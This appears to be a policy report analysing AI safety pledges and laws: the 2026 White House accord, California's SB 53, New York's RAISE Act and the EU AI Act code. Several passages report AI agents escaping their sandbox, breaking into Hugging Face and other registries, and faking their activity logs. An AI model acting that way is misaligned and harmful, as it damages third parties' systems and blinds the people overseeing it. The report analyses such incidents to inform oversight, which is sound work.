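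Wang and colleagues recommended that future pledges use precise language, fit the kind of company that signs them and let the public check the results. For example, each signatory could publish a report after six months on what it had done.

### How the Joint Commitment came about

Meta wrote the first draft of the 2026 pledge. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about it at a state dinner for China's president. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, adds that the idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson, who was sitting next to him. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, and circulated a draft. Huang and administration officials reportedly helped shape the text.

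The following week, on 29 September 2026, Trump hosted a White House lunch for technology executives. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed the document along with Trump. All but xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies, which had both signed in 2023, did not sign the new document.

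The one-page document is formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but it is also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the document's four commitments at length. Each company agrees to create four layers of control.

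1. The company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems they were not supposed to enter.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company also checks the controls.
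4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers.

The first layer covers training as well as release. This improves on the government's testing framework, which focuses on models nearly ready for launch.

The weak point is that the checkers have to establish whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a developer reviews its agents' activity once a week, an auditor could truthfully confirm that the reviews take place every week, even if an agent that broke into another company's network went unnoticed for days. The accord requires "robust" controls but does not define the word. Auditors in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similarly limited job.

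The Joint Commitment is also much narrower than the 2023 promises. Its four layers do not include labelling AI-generated content, protecting children or sharing information with rivals, and they do not expressly mention the theft of model weights, the area where companies scored lowest. Trump did announce one social obligation alongside it, saying the executives had agreed to win over opponents of new data centres by giving more money to local schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

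The outside auditor and the board committee are the main improvements since 2023, when the White House created no way to check whether companies kept their promises. But the accord does not follow most of the advice from Wang and colleagues. Its language is vague, and its commitments are the same for Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, as for OpenAI.

### Why "morally binding"?

Trump told reporters that the document was "morally binding" and "almost like a Constitution" (Singh, 2026, *Trump, tech executives sign ‘morally binding’ AI document*). He didn't explain "morally binding", but he most likely used the phrase because the accord is not legally binding. The administration announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

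Trump explained his reliance on the companies by saying that frontier models were so complex that it was very hard for an outsider to "get into" them. He also praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Earlier that day he had promised never to stifle the technology. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president also stressed that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

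A public promise to a president may still influence how companies behave. Trump signed the accord himself and took credit for it, so a company that openly broke it would embarrass him, and a president has many ways to punish a company. That pressure is political rather than moral, and it depends on whether the president cares about the promise. He might also put the same pressure on a company that has kept its promises but fallen out with him over something else.

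### The task force and its deadlines

On the day of the signing, Trump talked about a committee of perhaps ten people to oversee the accord. Five days later he announced a group he called the Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman. None of the four represents CAISSI, the government's testing body.

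The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to assess three sets of risks: those to computer systems and infrastructure, those from biological and other technologies with both peaceful and military uses, and those from a loss of control or accountability over models.

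The Joint Commitment originally had no timetable. On 3 December the task force met the six signatories, and the White House announced these dates:

| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up a safety-monitoring team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a roadmap, with dates, for building its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
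| Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The last commitment is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to have" the committee meet by then. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start a month before the company has minimum standards to audit. Because the standards are internal, the six companies could have six different minimums.

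The dates still make the pledge easier to check, because it is easier to establish whether a company has an auditor on 1 January than exactly when it has failed to be responsible. Reporters can ask all six companies who their auditor is, and a refusal to answer would itself be newsworthy.

It is much less clear what the government will learn. The deadlines require companies to announce a roadmap, but not to publish the auditors' findings or give them to the task force. Officials could ask for the findings, and a company might find it awkward to refuse.

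In the statement on the December meeting, the task force and the companies also repeated the government's view that recent AI discoveries about encryption posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That may well be true, but the public would have more reason to believe it if the task force had issued the reassurance without the companies it oversees.

### What can a pledge do without penalties?

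In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, a company gained 2 by rushing while its rival was careful. A pledge changes that company's decision only if it expects to lose more than 2 by breaking the pledge. Because there are no fines, that loss has to come from something else.

Publicity is the obvious way to enforce the pledges, since customers and employees may think less of a company that breaks its word. But somebody has to discover the breach, and that can take a long time. Wang and colleagues published their scores two years after the first companies signed, and they could report only what the companies had disclosed. Publicity is likely to work better for the new deadlines than for the quality of the controls, which few outsiders can judge.

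**Access to government** is valuable to companies that want permits, contracts and a say in future rules. But it was a weak reward for signing from the start, because Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch without signing anything. The six signatories may have gained more since then. The White House named only them as taking part in the December meeting, which set the first dates for carrying out the accord.

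**The threat of legislation** could be the strongest pressure on companies, because a company that expects a harsh law has a good reason to show that the law is unnecessary. According to the accord, it may "make sense" to turn its steps into law over time. But the companies have little to fear from Washington at the moment. Trump opposes new federal legislation on AI, and Duball reports that Speaker Johnson described the proposals of an earlier House task force as "rendered obsolete" and agreement in Congress as "elusive". Several states are less willing to wait. A pledge can even make a law less likely by giving politicians something to point to when voters ask what they have done.

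Consumer law gives a voluntary promise some legal force. The FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers, even if no law required them to make the claim. If a developer advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC would have a fairly simple case. A case against a company whose controls were real but not very "robust" would be much harder, because the word is vague. The FTC would also have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers about something that mattered to them. A promise that a company made to the president and never repeated to customers might not meet that test.

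The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek fines if the company violates it. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking its privacy promises to users. Facebook accepted an order to settle the case, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. The penalty came eight years after the original accusation, and a frontier developer could release many generations of models in that time.

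### The FTC chairman's two roles

The FTC, which could give the accord some legal force, is already investigating two of the companies that signed it, Anthropic and OpenAI. In mid-October the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The investigation began in the summer, before the accord existed.

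Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the agency is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices. Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and force it to change how it designs its models.

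On the day of the signing, Trump was asked about AI misuse and listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with it. He did not mention the FTC, but within a week he made its chairman, Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force. The FTC was investigating both Anthropic and OpenAI when Ferguson attended the 3 December meeting at which they agreed to the new deadlines.

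This arrangement has some advantages. A company may take a deadline more seriously when the official it is dealing with can subpoena its records. Ferguson will also know exactly what the signatories promised if his agency later has to decide whether they deceived anyone. Regulators who use the enforcement pyramid also combine persuasion with the power to punish.

But the two jobs can conflict. As a task force leader, Ferguson has an interest in the accord looking successful, which might make him reluctant to accuse a signatory of breaking it. Officials could also use the investigation as a bargaining tool, going easier on companies that cooperate with the White House on other matters. No public evidence shows that either has happened, and Ferguson has been wary of the industry, publicly distrusting its request for an antitrust exemption. The simplest protection would be for him to leave decisions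 about the signatories to the other commissioners or to career staff, though that works only if they are independent of the White House.

### The case for the accord

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which had criticised the secrecy of the testing framework, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation. Londono (2026) adds in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom to innovate. He said innovation makes models safer as well as more capable.

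Wang and colleagues criticize the 2023 pledges but see some advantages in voluntary measures. Companies can try different ways of meeting a promise and can aim higher than the law requires. The same promise can also apply in countries with very different legal systems. The Joint Commitment was also quick, taking about a week to go from a dinner conversation to six signatures, while Congress has spent years failing to agree on a law.

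Those involved disagree about how much the accord has achieved. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Dario Amodei both called the accord "a start", but Amodei told reporters that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion".

The best argument for the accord may be the board committee. If executives at OpenAI ignored warnings, as the *New York Times* reported, another internal team would not necessarily have helped, because the same executives could have ignored it. Under the accord, the auditors and the people running the controls report to directors who are supposed to be independent of management. A worried employee's findings therefore have a second way to reach people who can stop a project.

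How well this works will depend on the board. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to keep him in check.

### The case against it

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubted that the country should put "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and warned that the consequences would grow as models improve. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

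Supporters can reply that the accord doesn't replace the law. The FTC is using powers it already had, and a class action in a California court accuses OpenAI of violating an existing state law on computer access when its agents broke into Hugging Face. But these cases begin after something has gone wrong, and neither depends on the accord. They weaken the claim that AI companies face no consequences, but they don't show that the pledge adds any.

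Another objection is that the accord contains little that is new. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to do them. That criticism applies more to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the two highest scores on the 2023 promises, than to Nvidia, which scored only 50 percent, or xAI, which had never signed them. A common minimum could make a difference at the companies that had done the least, even if it changes nothing at those with the highest scores.

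Pascal's point about the race is harder to answer. The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI. The companies promise to fix problems promptly, but the four layers do not expressly require them to delay a release until they have done so. OpenAI stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, so a company can show restraint without an accord, but it lacks a reason to believe that its competitors will do the same.

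The audits could supply that reason if the companies are in a stag hunt. A developer that knew its rivals had passed a demanding inspection would have less to fear from being careful. But the reports go to each company's own board, so its rivals may learn only that an auditor exists. Even a one-page public statement from each auditor, describing what it examined and whether the company had fixed the problems it found, would help more. These statements would not cover Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers, which have promised nothing under the accord.

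If the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, better information won't be enough, and there has to be a penalty for breaking the promise. Congress could create one without writing detailed technical rules, by making the four layers compulsory and fining companies that ignore their own standards. The accord would then be a form of enforced self-regulation, but it would still need a minimum standard that the companies could not lower on their own.

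## California and New York laws that make companies' safety policies binding

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, whereas its White House pledges were not legally binding. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. Both laws are forms of enforced self-regulation, because the companies write the rules that the state enforces.

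### What California requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act, which defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Most of the duties apply only to large developers, which are frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. This spares smaller companies a lot of paperwork, but it also means that a start-up with a powerful model and few paying customers doesn't need a safety framework.

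The framework has to deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that the definition leaves out disinformation, discrimination and environmental damage.

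A developer must explain how it decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about a dangerous one, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights. It must also cover models that only its own staff use. But the act sets no particular standards for any of this, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, so a weak framework can still comply.

| What a large developer must disclose | Who receives it | When |
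|---|---|---|
| Its safety framework | The public | Always, with a yearly review |
| Its tests for catastrophic risk, the results and the part outsiders played | The public | By the day it releases a new model |
| Risks from models it uses internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| A critical safety incident | The same office, in confidence | Within 15 days of discovering it |
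| An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours |

The summaries of internal risks could be the most useful of these, because the federal testing framework focuses on models close to launch. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a portal where members of the public can also report incidents.

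The act also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager that the developer has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. Late changes to the bill removed protection for contractors, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

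A large developer that doesn't follow its framework, makes misleading statements about it or fails to file a report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, but the act sets no fine for those that don't.

### A skipped test

A developer's framework might promise that outside biologists will spend two weeks checking whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. If a rival then announces a launch for Friday, the developer's executives might stop the test after three days to release their own model on Thursday.

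Before SB 53, the developer would have broken a promise but probably no law. Now it has violated the act by failing to follow its own framework, and the attorney general doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous or has harmed anyone. The executives must also publish a report by Thursday. Admitting in it that the test stopped early would give the attorney general evidence of the first violation, and claiming that the test was finished would be a second one. An employee who helped run the test can report them in either case.

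The fine is small, however. Two violations cost at most $2 million, and a company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in that much in less than two hours. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million per violation late in the process, but even the original amount would have been small compared with the value of a lead in a large market. The publicity of a lawsuit may deter companies more than the fine does.

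The executives may also have a lawful way out, because a developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On Wednesday they could shorten the required test to three days, then release the model on Thursday and publish the justification weeks later. A judge might be skeptical of a change timed this way, but the act doesn't require a developer to wait before relying on a new rule.

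California has already had a dispute of this kind. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026). Nolan wrote that a violation could expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. No fine had been reported by early December.

### How much the frameworks promise

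If the developer in the example had promised only to test "as appropriate", three days might have been enough. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that such language is common. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

Anthropic had the highest score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers calculated that a company that copied the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could promise much more without inventing new practices.

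| Part of the framework | What it should settle | Median score | Score from copying the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Risk identification** | Which dangers to look for, including unfamiliar ones | 16% | 47% |
| **Risk analysis** | How much risk is acceptable and how to measure it | 17% | 39% |
| **Risk treatment** | Which safeguards to use, and whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| **Risk governance** | Who decides and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |

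Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words like "severe" without saying how anyone would measure severity. Most also avoided firm commitments on the biggest decisions. For example, they said they "may consider" a pause in development, but a prosecutor would find it very hard to show that a company had failed to consider one.

Several companies judged their own risks relative to their competitors'. If every framework contains a clause allowing this, one company's lower standard can release all the others from theirs without any of them breaking its own rules.

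The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, not how thoroughly they test their models or whether they follow the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. They took their benchmark from earlier work by one of the team, and AI companies might reasonably object to being compared with industries that have had decades to develop their methods. Still, low scores for vagueness matter more under SB 53, because a court can enforce only what a company has promised. The researchers note that it remains legally unclear what would count as violating a framework.

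The act may even encourage companies to promise less, since they can't be fined for breaking promises they never made. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. These changes are hard to blame on SB 53, because Stelling and colleagues had found commitments weakening before the act took effect, and Anthropic attributed its own change to competition.

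Two possible remedies are a minimum standard, which the act lacks, and outside audits. An earlier draft would have required annual audits from 2030, according to a separate analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final version only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. Seven of the twelve companies in the study scored zero on involving internal auditors, so at many of the companies it is unclear who would notice a skipped test.

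### The hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 faced its first serious test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI didn't have to report the hack to the state. Jonathan Snow, an official at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The act recognises only four kinds of critical safety incident:

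- Somebody steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

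No deaths or injuries were reported, so deception was the only plausible ground for a report. KQED explains the gap by saying that the act excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That explanation seems doubtful, because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive the company. After Snow spoke, the evaluation group METR reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The state could perhaps have argued that this was reportable deception, but it would also have had to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

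The late changes that reduced the fine also deliberately narrowed the definition by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. This gives officials fewer trivial reports, but it also excludes reports of near misses, which have been very valuable in aviation.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who had urged the veto, told Mission Local that they had no regrets. Khanna prefers federal regulation.

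OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation (Goryachev, 2026, *OpenAI Asks California to Strengthen SB 53*). The request may be sincere, but it also makes commercial sense, because OpenAI had to improve its monitoring after the hack anyway and a law would require its rivals to do the same.

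It is hard to tell how well the rest of the act is working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't count them. The Office of Emergency Services is due to give the legislature its first annual summary on 1 January 2027. The act requires the summary to combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names, so customers won't be able to use it to find a careful developer.

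### California sues OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in a San Francisco court on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

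The heading of Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The older laws let him ask a judge to order changes at OpenAI as well as payment, and he doesn't need to fit the hack into one of SB 53's four categories. SB 53 can still matter, because a business practice that breaks another law can also violate the unfair competition law.

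Bonta's main accusation resembles the skipped test. He says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, but ignored its own policies and missed signs that its agents had escaped. If those policies were part of its framework, the same facts could violate SB 53. He also alleges in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it withheld details of those incidents. The court has not yet ruled on these claims. But if the figure is right, Bonta learned more about OpenAI's accidents from his investigation than the act had required the company to report.

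Private groups can't sue for SB 53's penalties, so they have also turned to the unfair competition law. In November four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders and cites a series of incidents in which agents acted without human control.

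### New York's version

New York's legislature passed a different bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced much of it with California's text. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The original would have covered models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act uses California's definition of a frontier model and, like California's law, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must publish a framework and follow it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but $3 million for later ones.

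The two laws differ mainly in their regulators. New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will have broad powers to make and enforce rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. California's emergency office receives reports but has little power to add requirements. A regulator that can write rules might tell companies to replace phrases like "as appropriate" with commitments an inspector could check. It will also attract more lobbying, and the companies it oversees will know more about AI than its staff.

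New York will also require companies to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an article written by an AI model. The shorter deadline helps only if an incident meets the state's definition. If New York interprets its definition as narrowly as California does, a company could have another hack like July's without having to report it to either state.

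### Should states be doing this?

The usual objection to state laws is that a developer sells the same model across the country and can't easily follow 50 different sets of rules. Lawyers and engineers comparing state definitions could be doing safety work instead, and the burden is heavier for a start-up than for Google. President Trump made this argument in an executive order on 11 December 2025, which told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that he signed it shortly before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act.

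An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress can override one, which is called pre-emption, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters then tried to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill. In response, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, arguing that states must be free to protect their residents, especially children, from the risks of AI (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). Congress passed the defence bill without the provision.

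The objection is fairly weak against these two laws because New York copied so much from California. MultiState (2025) suggested that matching laws might also better withstand a federal challenge. California also tried to limit conflicts through SB 53, which stops cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The law also lets the state accept reports made under a federal system at least as strict. The incident reports that Trump's task force demanded in October might eventually qualify, if the federal government sets clear enough rules for them. The objection would be much stronger if a dozen more states passed laws with different definitions and deadlines.

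In September, Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote New York's original bill, joined an Illinois colleague in asking the leading developers to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Wiener and Bores had written binding laws, but they evidently thought those laws were not yet enough and that they also needed the companies' voluntary cooperation.

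### Two federal alternatives

Congress could replace these state laws with a stronger national law, but the main proposals would leave stricter state laws in place. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside the companies. None had become law by early December.

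Trahan's revised bill would let the regulator stop a model it found dangerous, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet beforehand. This would keep the law flexible while the science is immature. However, companies would have to guess what officials would tolerate, and officials would have to act quickly to stop a release that was days away.

Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. In the example of the skipped test, the executives could no longer launch on Thursday and pay a fine later. Their rival would need approval too, so neither company could gain by cutting the test short. This would address the prisoner's dilemma far better than a $1 million penalty. But approval is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and requiring it would give a few officials great power over which companies reach the market. A slow or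 captured regulator could protect the largest developers from newcomers. The MONITOR Act would also do little about accidents like the Hugging Face hack if it controlled only releases, because OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was still testing them.

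## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union (EU) already has several of the powers that the bills in Congress would create. Its AI Act imposes duties on every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, has been able to inspect those models, fine the companies and order a model off the market. The act describes the duties only in broad terms. Independent experts worked with companies, researchers and campaign groups to set out the details in a code of practice, which makes the act a clear example of co-regulation.

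All providers of general-purpose models must document them, give information to the businesses that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, guard against theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The act has no revenue test, so a start-up with such a model and few customers has the same duties as Google.

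The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Hill (2025) reports in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that enforcement starts only in August 2027 for models already on the market when the duties took effect.

### Writing the code

The Commission appointed independent experts from academia, industry and policymaking to lead the drafting. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, and the experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. They delivered the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and three weeks before the duties took effect. The Commission and a board of national representatives then accepted the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the act.

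| Chapter | Who it is for | What a signatory agrees to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | All providers | Fill in a standard form about each model for officials and for businesses that build on it |
| **Copyright** | All providers | Obey website owners' machine-readable refusals to let AI companies use their pages, respect paywalls and handle complaints |
| **Safety and security** | Providers of the most advanced models | Write a safety framework, test each model and report the results to the AI Office |

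The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the safety chapter, each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, as in California, but it has to explain that decision to officials, who can challenge it.

### Who signed, and why

The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI. None of the well-known Chinese developers is on the list. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the code's treatment of copyright. Meta refused to sign, complaining in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

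A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the act. Meta has to show its compliance in some other way, as does xAI for transparency and copyright. Signatories can rely on the code, which the Commission says will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. That benefit is modest, but companies also gain little by refusing. By contrast, a company that stays out of the Joint Commitment takes on no duty.

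xAI's choice fits the idea that developers have more to gain from cooperating on safety than on copyright. One company is thin evidence, though, and Meta rejected the safety chapter too.

The signatories have a joint taskforce that helps them apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs it, which should make it harder for rivals to use the meetings to discuss prices or launch dates.

### Reporting a serious incident

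The act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has widely criticised the wording as vague.

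The code replaces "undue delay" with deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

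The company then updates its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories must also have the staff and procedures to do this work.

Suppose an engineer discovers on Monday that one of her company's AI agents has broken into a hospital's network and copied its files. The company has until Saturday to tell the AI Office what it knows, even if it doesn't yet know how the agent got in. If the attack also caused a lasting shutdown at the hospital, the deadline might be Wednesday. The engineer therefore needs to know on Monday whom to call, and that person needs the authority to send an incomplete report.

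OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office, although California's law hadn't required it to report the hack to the state. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the EU's rules covered this hack but might not cover future incidents.

OpenAI did not report two other incidents, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (September 2026). In one, its agents used a German-language website as a makeshift discussion forum. In the other, independent researchers found that the agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.

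Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious" narrowly. That interpretation may be legally correct, since a forum full of agents' messages is hardly serious harm to property. But in both incidents agents used other people's systems in unexpected ways, and a regulator would want to know about that before agents cause real damage. Airline pilots report near misses because they lose little by doing so, whereas an AI company that reports one may be investigated.

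### Copyright and labels

The copyright duty applies to all general-purpose models, whatever their level of risk. EU law generally lets companies copy published works for data analysis unless the owner objects. A newspaper can object by putting a machine-readable refusal on its website, and companies that signed the code must ensure their software follows it. If the newspaper suspects that a company ignored the refusal, it can complain to the company and look for its site in the published summary of training material.

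The summary may not help the owner of a small site, because the Commission's template generally asks for only the largest 10 percent of the websites a company collected data from. Many developers published sketchy summaries or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (August 2026). That month the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with the copyright rules. Neither the act nor the code requires developers to pay authors, although owners who can refuse the use of their work are in a better position to negotiate a fee.

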